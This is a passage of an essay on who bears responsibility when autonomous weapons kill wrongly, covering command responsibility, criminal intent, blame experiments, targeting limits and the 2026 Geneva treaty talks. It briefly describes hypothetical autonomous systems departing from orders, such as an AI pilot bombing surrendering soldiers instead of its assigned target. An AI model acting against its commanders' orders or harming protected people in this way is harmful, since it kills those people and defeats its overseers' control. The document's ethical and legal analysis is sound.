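Schieman calls the responsibility that normally falls on the person who does the killing "the soldier's share". He argues that an autonomous weapon is a sophisticated tool that never has a share of its own, so people bear all of the responsibility. He borrows the political scientist Heather Roff's distinction between autonomy as governing oneself and autonomy as having the power or permission to carry out a task. A weapon can be autonomous in the second sense, but people choose its tasks and are responsible for that choice. The navy was responsible for where and when it laid Captor mines, whatever their error rate was.

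Schieman's main example is a human soldier, Private Steven Green. During a deployment to Iraq in 2005–06, Green and other American soldiers left their checkpoint, raped a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and killed her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived Green's criminal record to let him enlist. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and on a form for the combat stress team he listed killing Iraqis as his only interest. Schieman argues that Green's guilt does not reduce the fault of the officers who kept him in the field, and that they would have been negligent even if he had killed nobody. Officers who send out a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants would be at fault for a similar reason.

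That is persuasive for a weapon with known faults, because Green's superiors had so many warnings. It is less clear what follows when there was no warning. Suppose that testers try a drone's recognition software on 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The commander chooses a valley that most civilians have left, limits the search to half an hour, and sets the drone to fly home if it loses contact. A farmer who has come back for his animals is towing a long irrigation pipe behind his tractor. From the air, the pipe looks like a gun barrel, so the software classifies the tractor as a tank and the drone kills him. No test had included a tractor towing a pipe, and nobody had a particular reason to think of one.

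Schieman thinks people are "unquestionably" responsible for what such weapons do, even when nobody is sure of the weapons' limits. His answer to the objection that blaming the commander would be unfair is "so much the worse for fairness". This does not answer Sparrow, whose argument is about what is fair. The commander should explain the decision to launch, but blaming the commander for the farmer's death would be like blaming Green's officers if Green had been an exemplary soldier until that day.

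*The Start Button Problem* adds that anyone who activates such a weapon can foresee that it may make errors, but the farmer's death is foreseeable only in the sense that a general who sends out lorries can foresee road accidents.

A human gunner in the drone's place who saw the tractor from the same height and fired might have made an honest and reasonable mistake. He would bear little blame either, so the machine would not have created a responsibility gap. But if a careful gunner would have noticed that the "barrel" was dragging along the ground, a gunner who fired would be negligent. The drone cannot be negligent, and its testers and commander may have taken every reasonable care. This leaves a real gap, although it is much smaller than the one Sparrow describes, in which a machine knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers, an act that would make a human pilot a war criminal.

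Schieman would narrow such gaps by having commanders give capable weapons fewer permissions than their abilities seem to justify, somewhat as the law allows teenagers to do some adult things but not others. The US Navy does this with Aegis, generally keeping its fully automatic mode for last-ditch defence at close range. The policy would probably reduce the number of farmers killed, but it would not settle who is responsible when one is killed.

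### Shared responsibility

Seumas Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, puts more weight on how people act together. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts watch him through a drone's camera and confirm it, their commander orders an attack, and an operator fires. Each intentionally does one part of the job, believing that the parts together will achieve a shared end. Each is therefore responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the killing.

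Miller also applies this to autonomous weapons. If politicians and commanders deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that its effects are unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm it causes. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller separates responsibility from blame, so he could hold all of them responsible for the farmer's death without claiming that any of them did wrong.

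The account fits a drone crew better than it fits everyone who contributed to a weapon's development. The analysts and the operator know about each other and want the same result. But somebody may have been paid years earlier to outline tractors in photographs, without knowing that the pictures would train a weapon. That person contributed to the farmer's death but hardly took part in a joint action with the commander. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), from the US Naval Academy's ethics centre, considers cases in which everybody took reasonable care and the weapon still attacked unlawfully. It proposes a political form of collective responsibility for this "problem of many hands". The farmer's family would then know to address the country that sent the drone, but no individual would learn what to do differently.

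Miller more usefully suggests that institutions can close gaps by redesigning people's jobs. Nobody in the example had the duty to ask what farmers in that valley tow behind their tractors. An army could give that duty to a named officer, who would have to compare the test vehicles with local traffic before each search. If a similar death followed, investigators could find out whether the officer had made the comparison. Miller also argues that when many people in a unit jointly fail, courts could hold the unit itself criminally liable, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates.

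He would prohibit weapons that people cannot override, including the drone in the example if nobody could override it. He would permit supervised weapons only under restrictive conditions, for instance against a mass attack by enemy aircraft where no civilians are present. His account of shared responsibility therefore comes with a rule that would prevent many of the hardest cases.

### Can a commander be liable for a weapon's crime?

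International law already has a doctrine for officers whose subordinates commit crimes. Under superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if three conditions hold:

1. The commander had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes.
2. The commander knew about the crimes or, in the version that the International Criminal Court applies to military commanders, should have known.
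3. The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities.

Command responsibility is attractive here because it does not require the commander to have ordered or wanted the crime. Some lawyers would apply it directly to autonomous weapons, treating the weapon as the subordinate. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that this does not work.

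One of Spadaro's objections concerns control. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who support the direct approach, point out that a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon, replace it, or limit its area and hours. Spadaro replies that commanders can do this with every weapon, including a rifle, which nobody considers a subordinate. In the International Criminal Court's trial of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, who was later acquitted on appeal, the judges listed signs of effective control over troops, including the power to promote and discipline people and to start investigations. A commander cannot discipline a drone or refer it to prosecutors, and reprogramming it is not punishment.

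Spadaro's other objection is that superior responsibility depends on a crime by somebody else. A war crime requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, which a machine cannot have. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the act alone should be enough. They draw on the view that an officer can be liable for failing to prevent a killing even if a court excuses the soldier who did it, perhaps because of a mental disorder. Spadaro finds the comparison weak because such excuses are exceptional, while a machine never has criminal intent. She seems right about the present law, because if the weapon's act were enough, the commander would be liable for a crime that nobody had committed.

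The same rule also creates a difficulty higher up the chain of command. Suppose a sergeant launches the drone on a captain's orders. If the sergeant did not foresee the attack on the farmer and so committed no crime, the sergeant's superiors cannot be held responsible for one under this rule. The doctrine still applies to crimes committed by the people using the weapon, so a captain who learns that a sergeant is deliberately sending drones against civilians must stop it and report it.

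### The law on launching the attack

Prosecutors could instead charge the person who ordered or launched the attack. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. It generally requires intent and knowledge, which the court's appeals judges have interpreted as virtual certainty that the result will follow.

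In the farmer's case, the commander was far from virtually certain that the drone would attack a civilian vehicle. If 20 civilian vehicles were left in the valley and the true false-target rate was 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one such attack was about 2 per cent. With the 200 vehicles and 2 per cent rate used earlier, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. A commander who knew those figures could be almost certain that the drone would attack some civilian vehicle, but would not know which one. It is doubtful that using the drone with that knowledge amounts to directing an attack at civilians, because the commander's aim was still to destroy tanks.

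Other rules set a lower standard. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions covers attacks on civilians made "wilfully", and the Red Cross commentary on it includes recklessness in that term. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient when it convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. Launching an untested drone over a busy market could be reckless, but it would be hard to say the same of launching a well-tested one over a nearly empty valley.

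The need to show intent is also an obstacle to prosecution when people choose the target. After the American attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. The general who presented the findings said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. A machine makes prosecution harder mainly because it removes a person who might have had that intent.

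A state can be responsible even if no individual has committed a crime. The law requires those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions, such as verifying targets and choosing weapons that limit civilian harm. Spadaro notes that a breach of this duty is not an international crime in itself but can make the state responsible. But if the precautions in the farmer's case were adequate, the state may not have broken any rule.

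The table compares the farmer's death with a second death a month later. Between the two, investigators warn that the software mistakes tractors with pipes for tanks, but the army carries on as before.

| Legal route | What it requires | First death | Second death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander as the drone's superior | A crime by the drone | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Commander as the operator's superior | A crime by the operator, which the commander failed to prevent or punish | No | Possible, if the launch was a crime |
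| Direct liability under the Rome Statute's general rule | Intent, or virtual certainty of the result | No | Only if such an attack was nearly certain |
| Direct liability for a wilful attack | Intent or recklessness | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Responsibility of the state | A breach of its duties, such as feasible precautions | Probably not | Likely |

The warning matters more than the machine's autonomy in most of these rows. Spadaro says that after a first malfunction, a superior may have to stop using the whole system until it is fixed.

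Armies can also penalize commanders without proving a crime. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship. The navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. An army could treat the officer in charge of a drone unit the same way. Losing a command is a much lighter penalty than prison, so it needs less proof of fault.

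The philosopher John Danaher doubts that making commanders strictly responsible for robots would solve the problem. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* lists three of his objections: the rule may not match people's sense of who deserves punishment, it may discourage useful machines, and it is hard to apply in fragmented organisations. The last objection is weaker for an army, which has a clear chain of command, than for the network of companies behind a driverless car. The first still applies if the officer could have done nothing differently.

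### Two proposals for reform

Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Command Responsibility* (2021) for keeping the existing doctrine and designing weapons to fit it. He defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Designers would have to ensure that commanders can understand what a weapon can and cannot do, limit at least the time and place of its use, and investigate the causes of anything unexpected.

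In his example, an anti-tank weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander might send it only to a stretch of road far from towns, at a quiet hour, behind roadblocks that keep civilians out. Nearer to a town, the commander would need further controls, such as no-fire areas and perhaps a person to supervise the weapon.

Miller accepts that nobody may be criminally liable for a first, unforeseeable error. He compares it to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault, and denies that either case is a loophole. The commander must then investigate and prevent a recurrence, and could be criminally liable for continuing to use the weapon without doing so.

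The argument depends on recognising when an error repeats an earlier one. After the farmer's death, the army might add tractors with pipes to its tests, and the next drone might attack a lorry carrying a crane. The officers could call this another first error, while the victims' families could say the army already knew the software was bad at recognising long metal objects. A software update could restart the dispute. Investigators also need records, which a drone without a data link may not leave. Miller partly anticipates this when he says that commanders may have to severely restrict the weapons or stop using them unless they have AI whose reasons people can review.

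Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the law relies too heavily on individual intent. When a jammed drone attacks behind enemy lines, nobody may be able to verify what it detected, and he expects that commanders will rarely be prosecuted for drone killings they could not have foreseen. In November 2026 he called for a treaty that would place enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable. He complained that the experts' draft governments were then considering assigned no responsibility to those companies.

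Company liability could help the farmer's family, especially if they did not have to prove carelessness. It would also give manufacturers a reason to look for mistakes, and they can test far more vehicles than any field commander can. However, present American law gives manufacturers considerable protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a contractor generally escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company's liability should also have limits, since the company does not choose to use the weapon in that valley.

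### Do people blame the commander less?

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested whom people do blame, rather than whom they ought to blame as in these arguments, using a version of Sparrow's story about surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after checks for attention and native language, with 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to bomb a metal factory, but its pilot had bombed surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half of the conditions and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other half. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

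Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but still rated its responsibility above the middle of the scale on average. Sparrow had expected people to baulk at blaming a machine. They held the general more responsible when he sent the AI, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations in each country. The average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions, so participants seem to have shifted much of the blame from the pilot to the general.

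That is roughly what Schieman would recommend, except that the general who sent the AI still got less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bombs. In their discussion, Kneer and Christen say that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems, but the ratings of the general in their own study suggest the opposite.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), which measured blame by punishment, had a less reassuring result. According to Kneer and Christen's summary, superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. People may say that a commander is responsible and still be reluctant to punish him, or the results may differ because a failed errand is less serious than a massacre.

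Orders also seem to affect blame differently for people and machines. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier study in which a drone could either strike a terrorist and risk a child's life or cancel the strike and risk an attack. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for both. One likely explanation is that people expect a soldier to follow the chain of command and partly excuse one who does, but do not excuse a machine for the same reason.

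These experiments compared a person with a machine. None of them raised a weapon's autonomy step by step, so they don't show whether a commander gets less blame for a drone that searches for two hours than for one that searches for two minutes. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), which concerns workplaces, proposes that people shift responsibility onto the human member of a team because they see the AI as having less autonomy. If so, commanders might get less of the blame as their weapons came to seem more independent. People in the military may already see autonomous weapons as more independent. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator.

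### Do commanders feel less responsible?

There is less evidence about commanders' own sense of responsibility, and most of it comes from cadets or civilians. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) reports an experiment with military cadets. According to its preprint, they played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AI systems, yet an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult trials. They may have felt that they were causing the result but been less willing to accept responsibility for it.

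Experiments with money suggest that some people welcome the chance to shift responsibility to a machine. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who used an AI to help divide a sum gave significantly less to the other person, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. People behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to AI, and the AI carried out unethical instructions more often than human helpers did. Soldiers might object to a bad order, and that risk helps restrain commanders from giving one.

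Cheating for money is very different from ordering an attack, and the cadets were playing a game. But if the effect carries over to real attacks, commanders could feel less responsible for launching an autonomous weapon while the public is ready to hold them more responsible for it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and military teams that include AI, suggests that operators may feel less responsible when they defer to automation and more responsible when they distrust it. It proposes interviewing operators about particular decisions, including how much agency they felt they had and what affected it. An army could hold these interviews after exercises rather than waiting until someone has been killed.

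## How do armed forces and treaty negotiators try to keep weapons within their orders?

Blame and punishment cannot help the people a weapon has already killed, so armed forces and governments also try to prevent weapons from departing from their orders. They can have a person approve each attack, limit where and for how long a weapon searches, write instructions for what it does after losing contact, or agree on international rules. Each measure addresses a different part of the link between an order and what the weapon does.

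### Approving each attack

If a weapon must wait for a person to approve its target, the person selects the target, and the weapon is a guided one however sophisticated its software is. The approval specifies the particular object to be attacked, which an order to an autonomous weapon leaves open.

Sparrow doubted in 2007 that armed forces would keep requiring a person's approval for attacks for long. Battles were getting faster, and a machine that waits for a person may lose to one that doesn't. An enemy can jam or destroy the radio link that approval depends on. Once one country lets its weapons attack without approval, its rivals will feel pressure to do the same.

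The argument about jamming has held up best. Drones in Ukraine finish attacks on their own because jamming cuts their links, and the Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antenna for an operator's commands. Speed matters a great deal against an incoming missile and hardly at all against a bridge, but large numbers of weapons can also leave people too little time to check targets. Suppose 100 drones each find something that might be a tank every two minutes, and a person needs three minutes to check each one properly. The drones then find 50 possible targets a minute, and checking them all takes 150 people working without a break. An army with only 15 people to do the checking must ignore nine targets in ten or spend just 18 seconds on each.

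There is less evidence for the point about competition. Ukraine has as strong a motive as any country to stop requiring human approval, but it has not officially done so.

### Iran Air 655

Approval can also fail when a person really does make the final decision. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide whether the approaching aircraft was a threat. Its pilots did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Rogers authorised two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

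The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from recordings that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing and had received a civilian identification code from it. Members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, and one reported a code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. They attributed the errors largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, and concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. These findings are nearly the opposite of a popular account, found for example in P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War* (2009), in which the crew trusted a mistaken computer over the evidence that the aircraft was no fighter.

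The Navy had some interest in defending an expensive radar system, but the recordings support its finding, as does the judgement of the captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, who had decided that the aircraft was not a threat. The system's designers still share some of the blame, because its large screens did not show altitude, and a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

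The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 is therefore a better example of people trusting a computer too much than Iran Air 655, because the Patriot's computer was wrong and the crew followed it. A fully automatic Aegis might also have fired on the airliner, depending on the rules its crew had set, because the aircraft flew towards the ship and ignored warnings. Human approval kept the attack linked to Rogers's decision, and the missiles did exactly what he ordered, but his decision was wrong.

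### Limits on place, time and target

When nobody can approve each attack, the commander can still limit what the weapon has a chance to attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy, which it may have since replaced, requires weapons to finish their attacks within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further operator input before continuing. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the 2012 version required only a time limit. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

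How much such limits help depends on the traffic. For example, a valley of 50 square kilometres might have 100 civilian vehicles spread evenly across it and a main road that brings in another 120 every hour. A group of drones carries enough munitions to attack everything it classifies as a tank, and it misclassifies 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as tanks.

| Where the drones search | For how long | Civilian vehicles they see | Wrong attacks, on average |
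|---|---|---|---|
| The whole valley | 2 hours | 340 | 6.8 |
| The whole valley | 30 minutes | 160 | 3.2 |
| 5 square kilometres that include the road | 30 minutes | 70 | 1.4 |
| 5 square kilometres away from the road | 2 hours | 10 | 0.2 |
| 5 square kilometres away from the road | 30 minutes | 10 | 0.2 |

Cutting the search from two hours to half an hour roughly halves the average number of wrong attacks, because it spares vehicles that would have arrived later but not those already there. Moving the search away from the road reduces wrong attacks far more. Once the search is away from the road, shortening it does not change the average, but it still leaves less time for a crew to surrender or a ceasefire to begin while the weapon is searching.

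A commander could also cap the number of attacks. If the valley holds five tanks and the drones recognise 95 per cent of them, a two-hour search of the whole valley would produce an average of 4.75 attacks on tanks and 6.8 on civilian vehicles. With a cap of two attacks, an average of about 1.2 would be on civilian vehicles. Fewer civilians would die, but more than half of the attacks would still be mistakes.

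The American requirement has some gaps. It sets no maximum area or time, so an order to search a whole province for a week could satisfy it if the commander intended that. Because it ties the weapon to the commander's intentions, it helps little if those intentions are careless. A drone that loses contact can also keep attacking until its time runs out without breaking the requirement. Once it reaches its limits, it must stop because it cannot ask for input.

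A limit on time is easier to enforce than a limit on area. The enemy can jam the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position, but cannot jam a clock on board. An area limit can also rest on wrong assumptions, as it did when the merchant ship *Jagvivek* strayed into the Harpoon test in 1988.

The 2023 text loosened other safeguards. According to Scharre, the Pentagon once had to "ensure" that weapons met its standards, but now its testing must only "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The new wording is arguably more realistic, since no test can ensure how a weapon will behave in combat. The older text exempted some supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were on the spot, where they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new one lets the Pentagon put such a weapon on an uncrewed ship without that review, so supervision again depends on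 a radio link. The exemption covers only weapons that attack equipment. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that attack people, but senior officials must still approve them.

### Instructions for a weapon that has lost contact

Instructions that specify only a time and an area are crude. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes a more detailed kind, the advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directives in which patients set down the treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Devitt intends it for machines that act too fast for people to follow, machines that act so rarely that nobody can stay alert, and groups of machines too large for anyone to supervise.

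Officers with the authority to order an attack would first spend a long time working with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Trainers would slow down the simulation of a fast weapon so that officers could think through each decision, and speed up the simulation of an undersea vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. The officers would then decide what the system may do in which circumstances, with expert advice and away from the pressure of battle, and write this into the directive. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what the weapon did with what its commanders had authorised.

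For example, a directive for the drone in the valley might let it attack tanks but not lorries. It might require the drone to stay north of the river after losing contact, and to fly home if it detected a bus within 200 metres of a target. The commander might also record the expected number of wrong attacks as 0.2 and explain why the tank column was dangerous enough to justify that risk. Devitt's chapter proposes a way to develop the directives but does not specify such limits. It leaves the legal requirements and the evaluation of risks to whoever writes each directive.

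She compares a directive to a contract that binds both the AI and its developer. The developer's obligations are the useful part of the comparison, because a recognition program cannot make promises. The developer can promise to disclose known faults and can pay damages for hiding them.

Patients' directives have a mixed record. In "Enough: The Failure of the Living Will" (2004), Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that people are bad at predicting what they will want, and that the documents often fail to guide the doctors who need them. When a document does not cover what has happened, doctors can at least ask a relative, but nobody can give new instructions to a drone that has lost contact. Remote operation works for a slow boat with a working link. Devitt mentions the Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian surveillance boat that switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight,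 for instance to avoid a collision.

The directive therefore needs a default for events it does not cover, and the obvious one is to stop attacking. But this default protects people only if the drone can detect that something unforeseen has happened. The software that mistook the farmer's tractor for a tank detected nothing unusual, so the default would not have applied. Devitt accepts that a contract may not explain behaviour that nobody anticipated, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

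The medical case also differs morally, because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander accepts them on behalf of people in the valley who have not agreed to anything. Although signing the directive doesn't make the risk fair, it shows that a particular person knew about the risk and took it. This helps to meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control and makes it harder for the commander to plead ignorance afterwards.

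### The draft rules in Geneva

Governments have discussed shared limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause unnecessary suffering. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. An expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

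GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version that the group took into its 2026 meetings, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this description if a person sets the parameters of its targets. The description therefore covers the radar-hunting Harpy, and a government cannot exclude a weapon on the grounds that it attacks only what its orders describe.

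The draft would prohibit using such a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

1. A responsible chain of command, with people assessing the legal obligations.
2. Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
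3. Safeguards against the weapon significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during it.
4. A way to deactivate the weapon in time, a mechanism for it to destroy or disable itself, or both.
5. A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

Sparrow's learning weapon, which revises its beliefs as it operates, would have trouble meeting the third measure. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because a drone with no receiver could comply by destroying itself when its time ran out, even though nobody could recall it before then.

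Campaigners had wanted the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Scharre calls a centrepiece of its position at the UN. The draft's wording is a compromise between them. A state could argue that very little control is "appropriate", for instance over a ship's missile defences. "Meaningful" rules out control in name only, such as 18 seconds per target, but it also leaves open how much is enough. The limits on duration, area and number of attacks probably matter more than the adjective, because they would change what a weapon could do.

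The text lost some of its content before the group adopted it. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross complained in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft circulated in July no longer restricted the weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target when it is used to carry soldiers and stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilians, whereas a tank's status is unlikely to change in that way. A weapon instructed to attack the bus may identify it correctly but arrive after it has stopped being a lawful target.

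The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's Dutch chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a revised draft from September 3, which is consistent with Austria's complaint about timing. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

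### Weapons that target people

The Red Cross also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that a person's "presence, proximity or contact" can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The July draft did not contain this ban. The first part closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. If the drones near Bakhmut really attacked everything they saw, they would be illegal under this rule.

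The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of unlawfully harming civilians or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It adds that police forces might adopt the weapons and armed groups and criminals might acquire them. In August, its president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The red line was machines selecting people as targets on their own, according to Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»*.

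Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing humanitarian law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also said that the weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to control them. Whatever Russia's motives, the argument has some force. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and surrendering soldiers with any weapon. If engineers built a weapon that recognised raised hands more reliably than a frightened soldier does, the proposed ban would forbid that too, and more people might die as a result.

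However, existing law largely leaves each state to judge its own weapons, and the facts needed to judge them, such as false-target rates, are usually secret. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A ban raises the simpler question of whether a weapon may select people as targets.

The ban also addresses the orders that leave the most judgement to the weapon. An order to attack "enemy soldiers" requires much more judgement than an order to attack tanks. A tank is a military object whatever its crew is doing, but a man with a rifle may be an enemy soldier, a farmer guarding sheep, or a soldier trying to surrender, and the difference can lie in a gesture or in what he did a minute ago. The ban would not help a tank crew that was trying to surrender, because the weapon's target would be the tank. Still, it seems the better rule for now, because there is no good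 public evidence that any weapon can reliably recognise surrender.

Enforcing such a treaty would be difficult. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, but a drone that attacks tanks may need only a new file to attack people. Ukrainian experts could study the Molniya's software because its makers had left the memory unencrypted, but a government breaking a treaty would probably be more careful.

### What the review conference decided

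The member states met in Geneva on November 16, 2026, to decide what to do with the expert group's work. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed 25 days of negotiations on a binding protocol in 2027. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

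The conference ran past its last scheduled day into the early hours of Saturday, November 21. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened overnight. By about 2 a.m., the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings, but other reports agree on the outcome.

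According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument. States will decide only at the end whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States had argued for voluntary norms. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. A December 3 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

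Løvold thinks that states which want binding rules will now have to negotiate them outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Many countries destroyed their stocks under those treaties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either, and several NATO members near Russia have recently left the mine treaty because they fear an invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would face the same difficulty. It could fairly quickly bind the countries that signed it, but some of the countries most likely to use such weapons could stay out.
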